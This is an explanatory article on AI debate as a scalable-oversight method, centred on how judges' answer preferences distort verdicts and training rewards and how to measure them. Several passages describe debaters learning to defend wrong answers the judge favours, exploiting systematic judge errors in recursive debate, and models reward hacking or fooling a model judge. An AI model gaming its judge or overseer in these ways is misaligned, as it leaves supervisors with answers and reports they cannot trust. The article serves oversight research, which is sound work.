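# Answer preferences in language models and the reliability of AI debate

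## AI debate, its judge, and what an answer preference is

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for competing answers, and a judge, who is a person or a less capable model, decides which answer is correct. Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their human supervisors.

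Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely. This works only while people can recognise a good answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei observed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a person who cannot make a robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one, but that some answers contain flaws too subtle for the person to find. A second model could point out such a flaw. Its criticism might also be flawed, which another model could point out, and a debate continues this exchange until the judge has enough to decide.

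### The game proposed in 2018

In the simplest form of debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by leaving the other's errors unchallenged. The verdict is the training reward. Copies of one model debate each other many times, much as Go programs play themselves, and training reinforces whatever behaviour won. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. The judge's habits during training can therefore still affect the answers users receive.

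Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge can decide from this one line of argument, without hearing about the beaches or about other destinations such as Hawaii, provided that each debater has picked the strongest reply available.

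The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper supports the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 when it accepts a claim. In a debate of two moves, Alice picks a statement x to make H accept the claim q, and Bob picks a reply y to make H reject it. Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that she has a statement that makes H accept q whatever Bob replies. Each further move adds another "for some" (∃) or "for all" (∀). If the number of moves grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in games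 of limited length.

In the theorem, the theorist can choose H to suit the problem, but a real judge comes with leanings. The 2018 paper discusses this difficulty as belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by prior beliefs rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that will convince the judge otherwise.

Language models were too weak to debate at the time, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the first experiment used images. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed, revealing one pixel per turn to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels the debaters chose. Lying debaters succeeded most easily when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and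 colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant an honest debater could not show the black area where an 8 would have been white. The truth advantage, or how much easier it is to argue for the correct answer than for an incorrect one, can therefore vary with the answer because of the rules alone.

Experiments with language models have since given the premise some support. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debaters persuaded the judge more often when they had the correct side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same for all five debaters they rated. Theorists still worry about the obfuscated argument problem, in which a dishonest debater may build an argument so long and tangled that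 the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists this problem among the difficulties that newer protocols try to solve.

### One question from candidate answers to verdict

Most experiments offer two candidate answers, one correct, so that the experimenter can score the judge's verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote a hundred such pairs about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, about United States policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, the correct answer is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the incorrect answer is that it concentrated on exploratory research.

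Before reading any argument, the judge picks an answer and rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The experimenters assign a different answer to each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy writes an opening argument of at most 100 words without seeing the other's. In the second and third rounds, each can read the earlier rounds and attack the opponent's arguments. The judge then reads the whole transcript and again picks an answer and rates their confidence. A second version of the debate presents the same arguments in the opposite order.

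The experiment ends with the judge's pick, but in training that pick would become a reward. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model judge gives each answer a raw score. The argument for the winning answer earns the difference between the two scores, and the argument for the losing answer earns the negative of that difference. The difference equals the log-odds of the two answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models on debate verdicts reduced reward hacking, the habit of earning reward without doing the task.

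To test whether debate helps, experimenters compare it with consultancy and direct question answering. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In direct question answering, the judge is called blind because it sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments. Khan and colleagues tried all three methods on hard reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could not see. Model judges chose correctly 48% of the time when blind, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate.

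Beating consultancy is the easier of the two tests. By design, a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and nobody is there to expose it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but debate gave little or no gain over direct question answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The blind judge also matters because its choice is its prior answer, the answer a model gives before it reads any debate.

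### What counts as an answer preference

An answer preference is a model's tendency to favour one candidate answer for reasons other than its correctness or the arguments given for it. For example, a model judge might pick "exploratory research" in the supersonic question before reading any of the debate, because similar phrases often follow mentions of government technology policy in its training text. It would be choosing without using any facts about the 1970s. A mistaken belief can also create an answer preference: a judge that thinks supersonic airliners never flew will favour the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

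Knowledge also makes a model lean toward an answer, and on a single question this looks the same as a preference for a phrase. A model that has learned that airlines once flew supersonic passengers will correctly pick the restricted market. If the same two phrases are offered for another technology, where research is the right description, the knowledgeable model switches, while a model that merely favours a phrase does not. A prior answer mixes knowledge and preference. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, an untrained blind judge chose correctly on 67.2% of two-answer questions about passages it could not see, where guessing would give 50%. Its picks partly tracked the truth, but the percentage alone does not show how much of the remainder was preference and how much was chance. Later sections describe methods for separating them.

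Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer or speaker because of its place in the order. If the judge picks research when that side speaks last, and the restricted market when the order is reversed, it is favouring the last speaker. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found this bias in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It also favoured certain labels, such as "-1", regardless of which side had them. An answer preference depends on the content of the answer, so it remains when the order or labels change.

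A judge that favors long arguments can seem to prefer an answer when the side defending it writes more. It might pick research because its defender wrote 150 words and the other side wrote 80, and would pick the restricted market if the lengths were reversed. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits for this reason. Presentation can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants judged debates about detective stories in which one side might use extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These changes shifted verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimate for length alone was too uncertain to establish an effect. The study also kept only altered debates that swayed at least one of six model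 judges, so the 8.6-point figure measures the effect of manipulation selected to work and is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary differences in style.

A judge may also favour text that its own model produced. For example, a Gemini judge might accept the research answer when a Gemini debater defends it but reject the same answer from an equally skilled GPT debater. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability would suggest, and offered this bias as a possible explanation but did not test it. When both debaters are copies of one model, this bias has little effect on the verdict, but an answer preference still has its full effect.

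### Where the preference enters a debate

A debater's preference can affect which answer it chooses to defend. The 2018 proposal lets the debaters choose their answers, and some later formats let only one debater choose. Kenton and colleagues found that their debater model would choose the wrong answer in 12% of questions with a source text, 16% of text questions without one and 29% of questions with images. Some of those errors come from ignorance, and the counts do not show how many come from preference. Whatever the cause, the stronger model would then use its skill to argue for the wrong answer.

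Even when a debater cannot choose which answer to defend, its preference can still affect how well it argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that the premise about lying does not cover a debater that believes the false answer it defends. Such a debater is not lying, and may argue as effectively as an opponent with the correct answer. On moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, their four models won more often when arguing for the side that matched their prior answer.

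The judge's preference affects which answer wins. In the same 2025 study, one judge model decided each question many times, with different debaters. It settled on the same side in 77.7% of verdicts after consultancy and in about 85% after debate. Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the judge's prior answers played a large part. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not record how the judge would have answered without arguments. Some of the dilemmas also had one side that was plainly easier to defend, and a judge with no preference would repeatedly choose that side too.

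### Pre-training and later training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The probabilities it learns reflect how people write as well as what is true. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed why the most likely answer may not be the right one. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", share a fixed total of probability, so a correct answer can score low because its synonyms take up part of that total. A stock phrase, meanwhile, can score high under almost any question. They correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely that option was in the first place. Models can also amplify imbalances in their training text, as *How far can bias go?* (2024) found when it traced unequal representation from pre-training data to the finished model.

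After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), then apply RLHF or a similar method. Each step can add leanings, for instance when the training examples repeatedly favor one kind of answer. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found human-like biases in instruction-tuned models and suggested that similar questions and answers in the tuning data might be the cause, but did not establish this.

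In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), three of the earlier paper's four authors, fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where higher is better, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

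Later training still changed individual scores substantially. On one measure of belief bias, which runs from −1 to 1, T5 went from −0.03 before tuning to 0.50 in its published instruction-tuned version, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pre-training. The pattern recurred in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral. These models were small by current standards, and the tests covered general biases in reasoning and decision-making. The result therefore makes pre-training a likely source of answer preferences in debate, but does not show that it is the main one.

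Debate experiments seldom show whether an answer preference comes from pre-training or later training, because most use models that have been through both. Anthropic's 2023 experiment started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Kenton and colleagues note that RLHF had trained all their debaters and consultants for honesty, among other qualities, which may weaken those assigned a wrong answer. If such a debater argues badly for an answer, the cause could be pre-training, later training, or a trained reluctance to defend what it takes to be false. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models tuned only to be helpful, which would remove the effect of honesty training but would not separate the effects of pre-training from those of the remaining tuning.

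## How an answer preference changes verdicts and rewards

A judge that leans toward the wrong answer can still reach the correct one if the arguments for it are strong enough. A simple model gives a feel for how strong they must be. It is an illustration and comes from no experiment. In it, the judge's log-odds for an answer after the debate (L) equal its prior leaning (b) plus the net weight of the arguments (w):

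L = b + w

The net weight is the weight of the arguments for the answer minus the weight of those against it. The judge's probability for the answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log-odds, so log-odds of 0 mean 50% and log-odds of 1.39 mean 80%. The leaning reflects the prior answer, and both mix knowledge with answer preference.

### A judge at 80% for the wrong answer

Suppose the judge initially gives the wrong answer a probability of 80%, and the debate shifts the log-odds by 1.0 towards the correct answer. The judge's log-odds for the wrong answer fall from 1.39 to 0.39, which is a probability of about 60%. If the judge picks each answer as often as its probability implies, it still errs on about 60% of such questions. After the same debate, a judge with no initial preference would err on about 27%.

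| Judge's leaning | Correct before the debate | Correct after arguments worth 1.0 for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| 80% for the correct answer | 80% | 92% |
| 80% for the wrong answer | 20% | 40% |
| 80% for one answer, correct on half the questions | 50% | 66% |

A leaning that is right on half of two-answer questions reflects no knowledge, so the last row shows the effect of answer preference alone. It removes about 7 of the 23 percentage points that debate would otherwise have added to the judge's accuracy. The arguments would have to favour the truth by about 1.45 instead of 1.0 to bring accuracy back to 73%. A leaning of the same strength raises accuracy above 73% if it is right on more than about 64% of questions, and to 81% if it is right on 80%.

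These figures depend on how the judge turns a probability into a verdict. A judge that always picks the likelier answer would be right on every question if it had no leaning, and on exactly half of them with the leaning in the last row. With that leaning, arguments of strength slightly above 1.39 would make it right on every question instead of half. In practice, argument strength varies between debates, so accuracy rises gradually rather than jumping.

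Another assumption of the model is that an argument has the same weight whether or not it agrees with the judge's leaning. Liu and colleagues used an equation of the same form for their human participants, in which the log-odds of a verdict are a baseline plus a shift toward the manipulated side. If the baseline is even, their average effect of 8.6 percentage points is a log-odds shift of about 0.35, a quarter of the leaning in the example. But they chose the equation in advance, and their baseline describes verdicts that already reflect the arguments in the unaltered debates, so their result cannot show that the effects of leanings and arguments add together. If a judge gives half weight to arguments against its leaning, the 1.0 in the example counts as 0.5 and the judge errs 71% of the time.

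### Rewards when the experimenter assigns the sides

In training, the judge's verdict, including the effect of its leaning, becomes the debaters' reward. With assigned sides, the experimenter decides which answer each debater defends. If the reward is the judge's log-odds for the debater's answer, as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, one debater receives b + w and the other receives −(b + w). In this model, neither debater can change the leaning b by arguing, so it adds a constant to every reward a debater can earn on a given question and side.

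Reinforcement learning can remove such a constant. A common method samples several arguments, subtracts a baseline such as their average reward from each reward, and makes the arguments with rewards above the baseline more likely. Suppose the debater with the correct answer writes two arguments for the judge in the example, with net weights of 0.6 and 1.4. Their rewards are −0.79 and 0.01, which average −0.39. Subtracting the average gives −0.4 and +0.4. A judge with no leaning would have given rewards of 0.6 and 1.4, which also become −0.4 and +0.4 after subtraction.

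Adding a constant to the reward does not change the expected update. That update is E[(r − c)∇log π(y)], where π(y) is the probability that the debater writes argument y, r is the reward for it, c is the baseline and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The probabilities of all possible arguments sum to one, so E[∇log π(y)] = 0 and the constant drops out. Each question and side needs its own baseline to fully remove the effect of the answer preference from individual rewards. A baseline averaged over many questions, or over both sides, leaves part of that effect, which cancels over many samples but can make each update noisier.

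This result covers only a leaning toward a final answer. A judge that thinks supersonic airliners never flew will also be too ready to accept any argument that relies on that belief. The extra credit such an argument gets depends on what the debater writes, so it belongs to w, and training will reinforce arguments that exploit it. A baseline also cannot help if the judge discounts evidence against its leaning, because the same improvement in an argument then raises the reward less for the side the judge leans against.

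Some experimenters may prefer to reward a debater with its probability of winning. The judge's leaning then has a second effect, because the same argument changes that probability less when the judge is already nearly sure. The probability p changes with the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided judge and 0.16 for a judge at 80%. An argument that adds 0.1 to the log-odds therefore raises the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points with the undecided judge and 1.6 with the judge at 80%. The reduction is the same for both debaters, since p(1 − p) does not depend on which answer the judge favours.

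At 80% this loss is modest, and it shrinks if the arguments bring the judge down to 60%, where the rate is back to 0.24. For a judge at 99% the rate is 0.01, and debaters learn almost nothing from the question. Training on win probabilities therefore gives most weight to questions on which the judge is undecided, and little to those on which it is confidently wrong.

### Rewards when a debater chooses its answer

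When a debater chooses which answer to defend, the trainer can no longer subtract the leaning as a constant. With the judge in the example, defending the wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.39 and defending the correct one earns −0.39, which correspond to win probabilities of 60% and 40%. The debater therefore does better by defending the wrong answer, even though the arguments favour the correct one.

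A separate baseline for each side would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any reward for choosing the correct answer, so the debater would learn only how to argue. With a single baseline per question, the debater learns to choose the wrong answer whenever the judge's leaning toward it exceeds the net weight of the arguments for the truth. In the example, the threshold is a leaning of 1.0, or 73%, and below it the debater still earns more reward by choosing the correct answer.

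To benefit from the judge's preferences, the debater must also be able to predict them. If they varied from question to question without any pattern, the debater would gain nothing from them on new questions. A preference for familiar phrases, or for answers that match a common misconception, is easier to predict, and a debater may learn it over many rounds of training.

These calculations show which behaviour earns more reward, but training may fail to find that behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a debate in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. They designed the rewards to follow the theory behind the method and trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed little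 information. These small models sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that larger models trained against a model judge without an opponent learned to fool the judge.

### When debaters and judge share the leaning

An opponent can correct a judge only by raising the point that the judge has missed. In the 2018 game, where both debaters choose their answers, the reward alone can keep them from raising it. If two equally skilled debaters face the judge in the example, each does better by defending the wrong answer, whatever the other does. Both therefore defend it, even though both may know the correct answer.

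If the debaters share the judge's leaning, this can happen without any such calculation. Suppose two copies of a model and a judge from the same family all assume that supersonic airliners never flew. When asked about United States policy in the 1970s, the first copy picks exploratory research because it thinks that answer is correct. The second copy has no objection, and the judge gets the answer it expected. In the model, w is then zero and the judge's probability for the wrong answer stays at 80%.

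Assigning sides ensures that a debater argues for the restricted market, but not that it argues well. A debater that merely favours the phrase "exploratory research" may still have learned about the airliners, and being told to defend the other side gives it a reason to mention them. A debater that never learned about them cannot do so, and neither can a second copy of the same model. If the uninformed debater's case carries a weight of only 0.5, the judge errs 71% of the time instead of 60%.

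Something similar can happen with different models, because developers train them on much of the same text. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, developed a theory of such shared misconceptions. In their debates, several models answer a question, then each reads all the answers and responds again, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. The debates have no judge, no assigned sides and no reward for winning.

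The theory rests on latent concepts, which are the ideas that lie behind a piece of text. A model first infers which concept θ lies behind the question and then writes a response that fits it. Estornell and Liu assume that the question and the other models' responses influence the new response only through this inferred concept. The probability of a new response z is then proportional to

Σ_θ P(z | θ) · P(x | θ) · P(θ) · Π_j P(z_j | θ)

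where x is the question and z_j is the previous response of model j. The first three factors describe what the model would do on its own, and the final product describes the pull of the group. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two concepts turns the products into sums: the model's own leaning plus a contribution from each response. This is the same additive form as L = b + w.

Suppose that six models each give a response that is twice as likely under a mistaken concept as under the true one. Under this formula, the six responses together multiply the odds of the mistaken concept by 2⁶, or 64, even if all six models are copies repeating one error. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the next response comes to depend on a single concept and the question loses its influence. They also prove that with identical models, the most likely concept eventually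 stops changing between rounds.

A model has a misconception when it rates a wrong concept θ′ as a better explanation than the true concept θ* for more than half of the questions that θ* generates. A theorem based on this definition shows that the models' expected accuracy in the final round of debate falls as more of them share the same misconception. Adding models of the same kind would not help, since they would probably share it too.

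Estornell and Liu varied how many of 11 responses gave a particular answer and found that models became more likely to repeat that answer as its share grew. In their experiments, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%, but only from 61% to 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Copies of a model may make different arithmetic mistakes, which the others can catch, but repeat the same falsehoods. The experiment does not establish this explanation, but the arithmetic result shows that even identical models can correct one another.

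Estornell and Liu propose keeping only the most varied responses between rounds, favouring those most relevant to the question, and having a model list and refute the errors in each response. With all three changes, GPT-3.5 reached 69% on TruthfulQA.

Much of the theory does not apply to debate before a judge. The limit theorems concern large numbers of similar responses, whereas two debaters with assigned sides always disagree. The formula also treats every repetition as new evidence, but a judge that knows it is reading copies of one model need not do so. Nor are participants in the discussions the theory describes rewarded for finding errors. As in the theory, though, a judge with a misconception interprets both sides' arguments according to that misconception. If both debaters choose the same wrong answer, their agreement can also look like two independent confirmations.

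### Systematic errors and the dishonest debater

An accuracy score does not show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Asking the judge many times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones. The judge with no leaning is right 73% of the time after the debate, and the majority of 11 independent verdicts on a question is right about 95% of the time. The judge that leans toward the wrong answer is right 40% of the time on a single verdict, but a majority of 11 is right only about 26% of the time.

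Judges make systematic errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined debates in which one model proposes an answer, a second criticises it and a judge rules on it. In 14 of 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, at least 70% of the judge's errors were acceptances of a wrong proposal. In one pairing with a weak judge, the errors were more evenly split. This pattern shows a bias toward the proposer, which differs from a preference for particular answers. The percentage also depends on how many proposals were wrong, since a judge can wrongly accept only those.

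Systematic errors are more dangerous when the debaters can influence which questions the judge answers. In recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly split a hard problem into simpler ones until they reach questions the judge can answer directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a version in which a computation of T steps splits in two at each of log T levels, so a million steps need about 20 levels. The judge's answers to a few small questions can then settle a very large one.

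Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could allow the dishonest debater to win a recursive debate. According to Carro and colleagues, who discuss the argument in their 2026 study, Voudouris and colleagues consider a judge's average accuracy an insufficient safeguard because what counts is how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can steer it toward. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries could help if the jurors are diverse, but expect little from jurors with the same biases. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in panels of identical models. When most members of a panel had been prompted with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

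*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists judges' prior beliefs among the sources of systematic error. AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sets out the problem for debate more formally. Even if a judge is wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally ask, the judge may be wrong on a larger fraction of the questions that trained debaters produce. If a judge errs on 1% of questions, scattered at random, and a debater can choose among 200 of them, the chance that at least one will mislead the judge is about 87%.

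This helps a dishonest debater only if the debater can find that question and lead the debate to it, and the honest opponent cannot lead it elsewhere. An answer preference makes the question easier to find than randomly scattered errors would, because the preference follows a pattern that debaters can learn. Whether the debater can then lead the debate there depends on the format. In most experiments with language models, the question and both candidate answers are fixed in advance, so the debaters can choose only their arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance and do not test the worst case.

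UK AISI suggests a rule for debates in which the judge has blind spots in unknown places. Alice tries to establish a claim, Bob tries to refute it, and Bob may replace the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. The protection depends on measuring ε against the right distribution of questions. A commenter on the post points out that the rule can also block true claims, because all the judge's answers that bear on a narrow topic may fit within ε, and Bob could then replace every one of them.

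## Measuring the judge's preference before the debate

To find out how much a judge's preference affects its verdicts, an experimenter has to measure that preference before showing the judge any arguments. Carro and colleagues point out that a judge that scores well after a debate may have been able to answer correctly without it.

### Asking a blind judge

The experimenter takes the prompt the judge will get in the debate, removes the transcript and asks for a verdict. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the task description and any rule about ties. In a proposer-critic debate, the judge without a transcript sees only the question and the proposed answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this baseline and found that Claude Opus 4.5 accepted too few correct answers, while the Qwen and Gemini judges tended to accept whatever the proposer offered.

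Kenton and colleagues ran the blind judge as a separate condition, whereas Carro and colleagues asked the same judge before and after the debate. If the judge is a model, the experimenter can use separate copies for the two answers, so that the first cannot influence the second. Either way, the experimenter needs the result for each question as well as the average.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that a model can show very different preferences when it answers a question in an ordinary chat than when it acts as a judge. They collected questions on which people disagree or nobody knows the answer, such as whether there are parallel universes, and tested five models in three roles. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When judging, it compared two short arguments, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In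 the debate condition, two copies of the model argued for three rounds and a third copy judged, and it could also declare a tie. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on unsolved questions.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 0% | 67% |
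| Mistral 7B | 100% | 11% | 42% |

A model that calls a question open in a chat may still take a side as a judge, so the experimenter should measure its preference in that role. The pattern has exceptions. On a set of ambiguous language problems, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral more often when judging a debate (59% of the time) than when answering (10%).

The share of ties also doesn't measure which side a judge prefers, if any, since a judge that picked sides at random would never tie and would have no preference. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models debate, because each judge's share of ties stayed about the same. But a judge could switch sides and still tie equally often.

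The conditions differed in more than the role, because the judges also had arguments to read. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o one-word answers to judge, it became extremely neutral. A blind judge that is allowed to declare a tie could do so on nearly every question, which would hide a leaning that affects its later verdicts. It is safer to make the blind judge choose an answer or to record its probabilities.

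### Changing the order, the labels and the wording

A single blind verdict may reflect position bias, so the experimenter asks again with the answers swapped. Suppose the judge's log-odds for "exploratory research" in the supersonic question are 1.9 when that answer comes first and 0.9 when it comes second. If the effects of preference and position add, the judge's preference for the answer is the average, 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. The effect of coming first is half the difference, 0.5.

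The size of position bias varies widely between current models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented each pair of responses to 21 judge models in both orders and measured how far the share of choices for one position departed from 50%. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent judgments on 908 pairs of summaries when their order changed. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of these pairs and the first both times in only one.

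Averaging over the orders removes position bias from the total, but it does not make the judge better at evaluating answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the orders detectably improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons. All 8 involved the judges with the strongest position bias.

Labels can matter as much as order. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a judge of debates from debate.org. In the sample, the side supporting the motion (Pro) and the side opposing it (Con) each opened half the debates and won half of them by audience vote. When Pro was labelled A and Con B, GPT-3.5 named Pro the winner in 61% of the debates that Pro closed and 33% of those that Con closed. When Pro was labelled 1 and Con -1, the figures fell to 37% and 11%.

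After the researchers shuffled both labels and positions, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, and GPT-4 did so less clearly. The researchers suggest that the model tends to agree with the motion. This remaining lean comes closest to an answer preference, but GPT-3.5 had already read the debates, so the study cannot show that the lean existed beforehand.

A blind test cannot detect the last-speaker effect, because nobody has spoken yet. The experimenter has to control for it in the debate, by reversing the speaking order or having both sides write at the same time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also found a significant bias towards the second debater when the debaters took turns, so the effect is not confined to GPT-3.5.

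The last variation is to paraphrase the question. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, some of which contradict common sense, such as a hand with six fingers. They recorded which answer a model favoured without the image, much as an experimenter records a judge's prior answer without the arguments. They asked the same yes-or-no question in four wordings, each with the two claims in both orders. A model counted as favouring five fingers only if it said yes when that claim came first and no when the claims were reversed, which rules out a habit of saying yes.

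Qwen3-VL-32B favoured the ordinary answer on 24% to 57% of questions, depending on which of the four wordings was used, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did so on 0% to 47%. A preference that appears under only one wording may therefore come from the prompt and be absent in the debate.

### Showing the answers without the question

The experimenter next removes the question and shows the judge only the candidate answers. If the judge still picks "exploratory research", something in the answers causes that choice.

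Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran this test on 12 models, all of which scored well above chance. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of school science questions, most of which have four options. Some of the models' success came from superficial cues. In one question, about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

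In their written reasoning, the models more often drew on facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Success on an answer-only test can therefore reflect knowledge too, so the test is most useful when the experimenter reads the reasoning as well as counting the models' choices.

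The answer options alone may also reveal which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. When the researchers only prompted the model, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, which shows how much it uses such cues by default. The trained score matters to anyone who plans to train the judge, because it shows how much a model can learn from these cues. Anthropic's 2023 experiment also trained a blind judge.

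Wrong answers written by a language model may be especially easy to spot. On the older MMLU, which has four options per question, the trained model scored 39%, 14 points above chance. On MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, the margin was 31 points. The two tests also differ in other ways, but an experimenter who has a model write the incorrect answers for a debate has good reason to run this check first.

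Removing the question leaves the judge with an odd prompt. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) avoids this with a control that pairs each question with the options from another. A model that relies on the question should then choose the option that was correct for the original question no more often than chance. If a debate judge chooses it more often than that, it is responding to the answers alone.

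### Probabilities and answer-level calibration

A verdict alone does not show whether the judge leans at 55% or 95%. If the model's weights are public, the experimenter can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open models this way but had to use written answers for closed models because their probabilities were not accessible. For a closed judge, the experimenter can ask for a confidence from 0 to 100, as Carro and colleagues did, or repeat the question and count the answers. Stated confidence may not match how often the judge would give the same answer, so comparing the two on a sample is worthwhile.

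Answer-level calibration corrects for how common an answer's wording is by subtracting how likely the answer is without the question from how likely it is with it. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, gives the score of an answer A as

S(A) = log P(A | question) − log P(A | neutral prompt)

where the neutral prompt has the usual format but no question, so that a model without a preference should find all the answers equally likely. The formula is equivalent to the correction by Holtzman and colleagues for competing wordings. Here is how it might work on the supersonic question, with invented probabilities.

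| Answer | With the question | Without the question | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Restricted an existing market | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | 1.79 |

The raw probabilities favour research over the restricted market by two to one. But without the question, research was already eight times as likely as the restricted market. Adding the question multiplied the probability of research by 1.5 and that of the restricted market by six, so the calibrated scores favour the restricted market by four to one.

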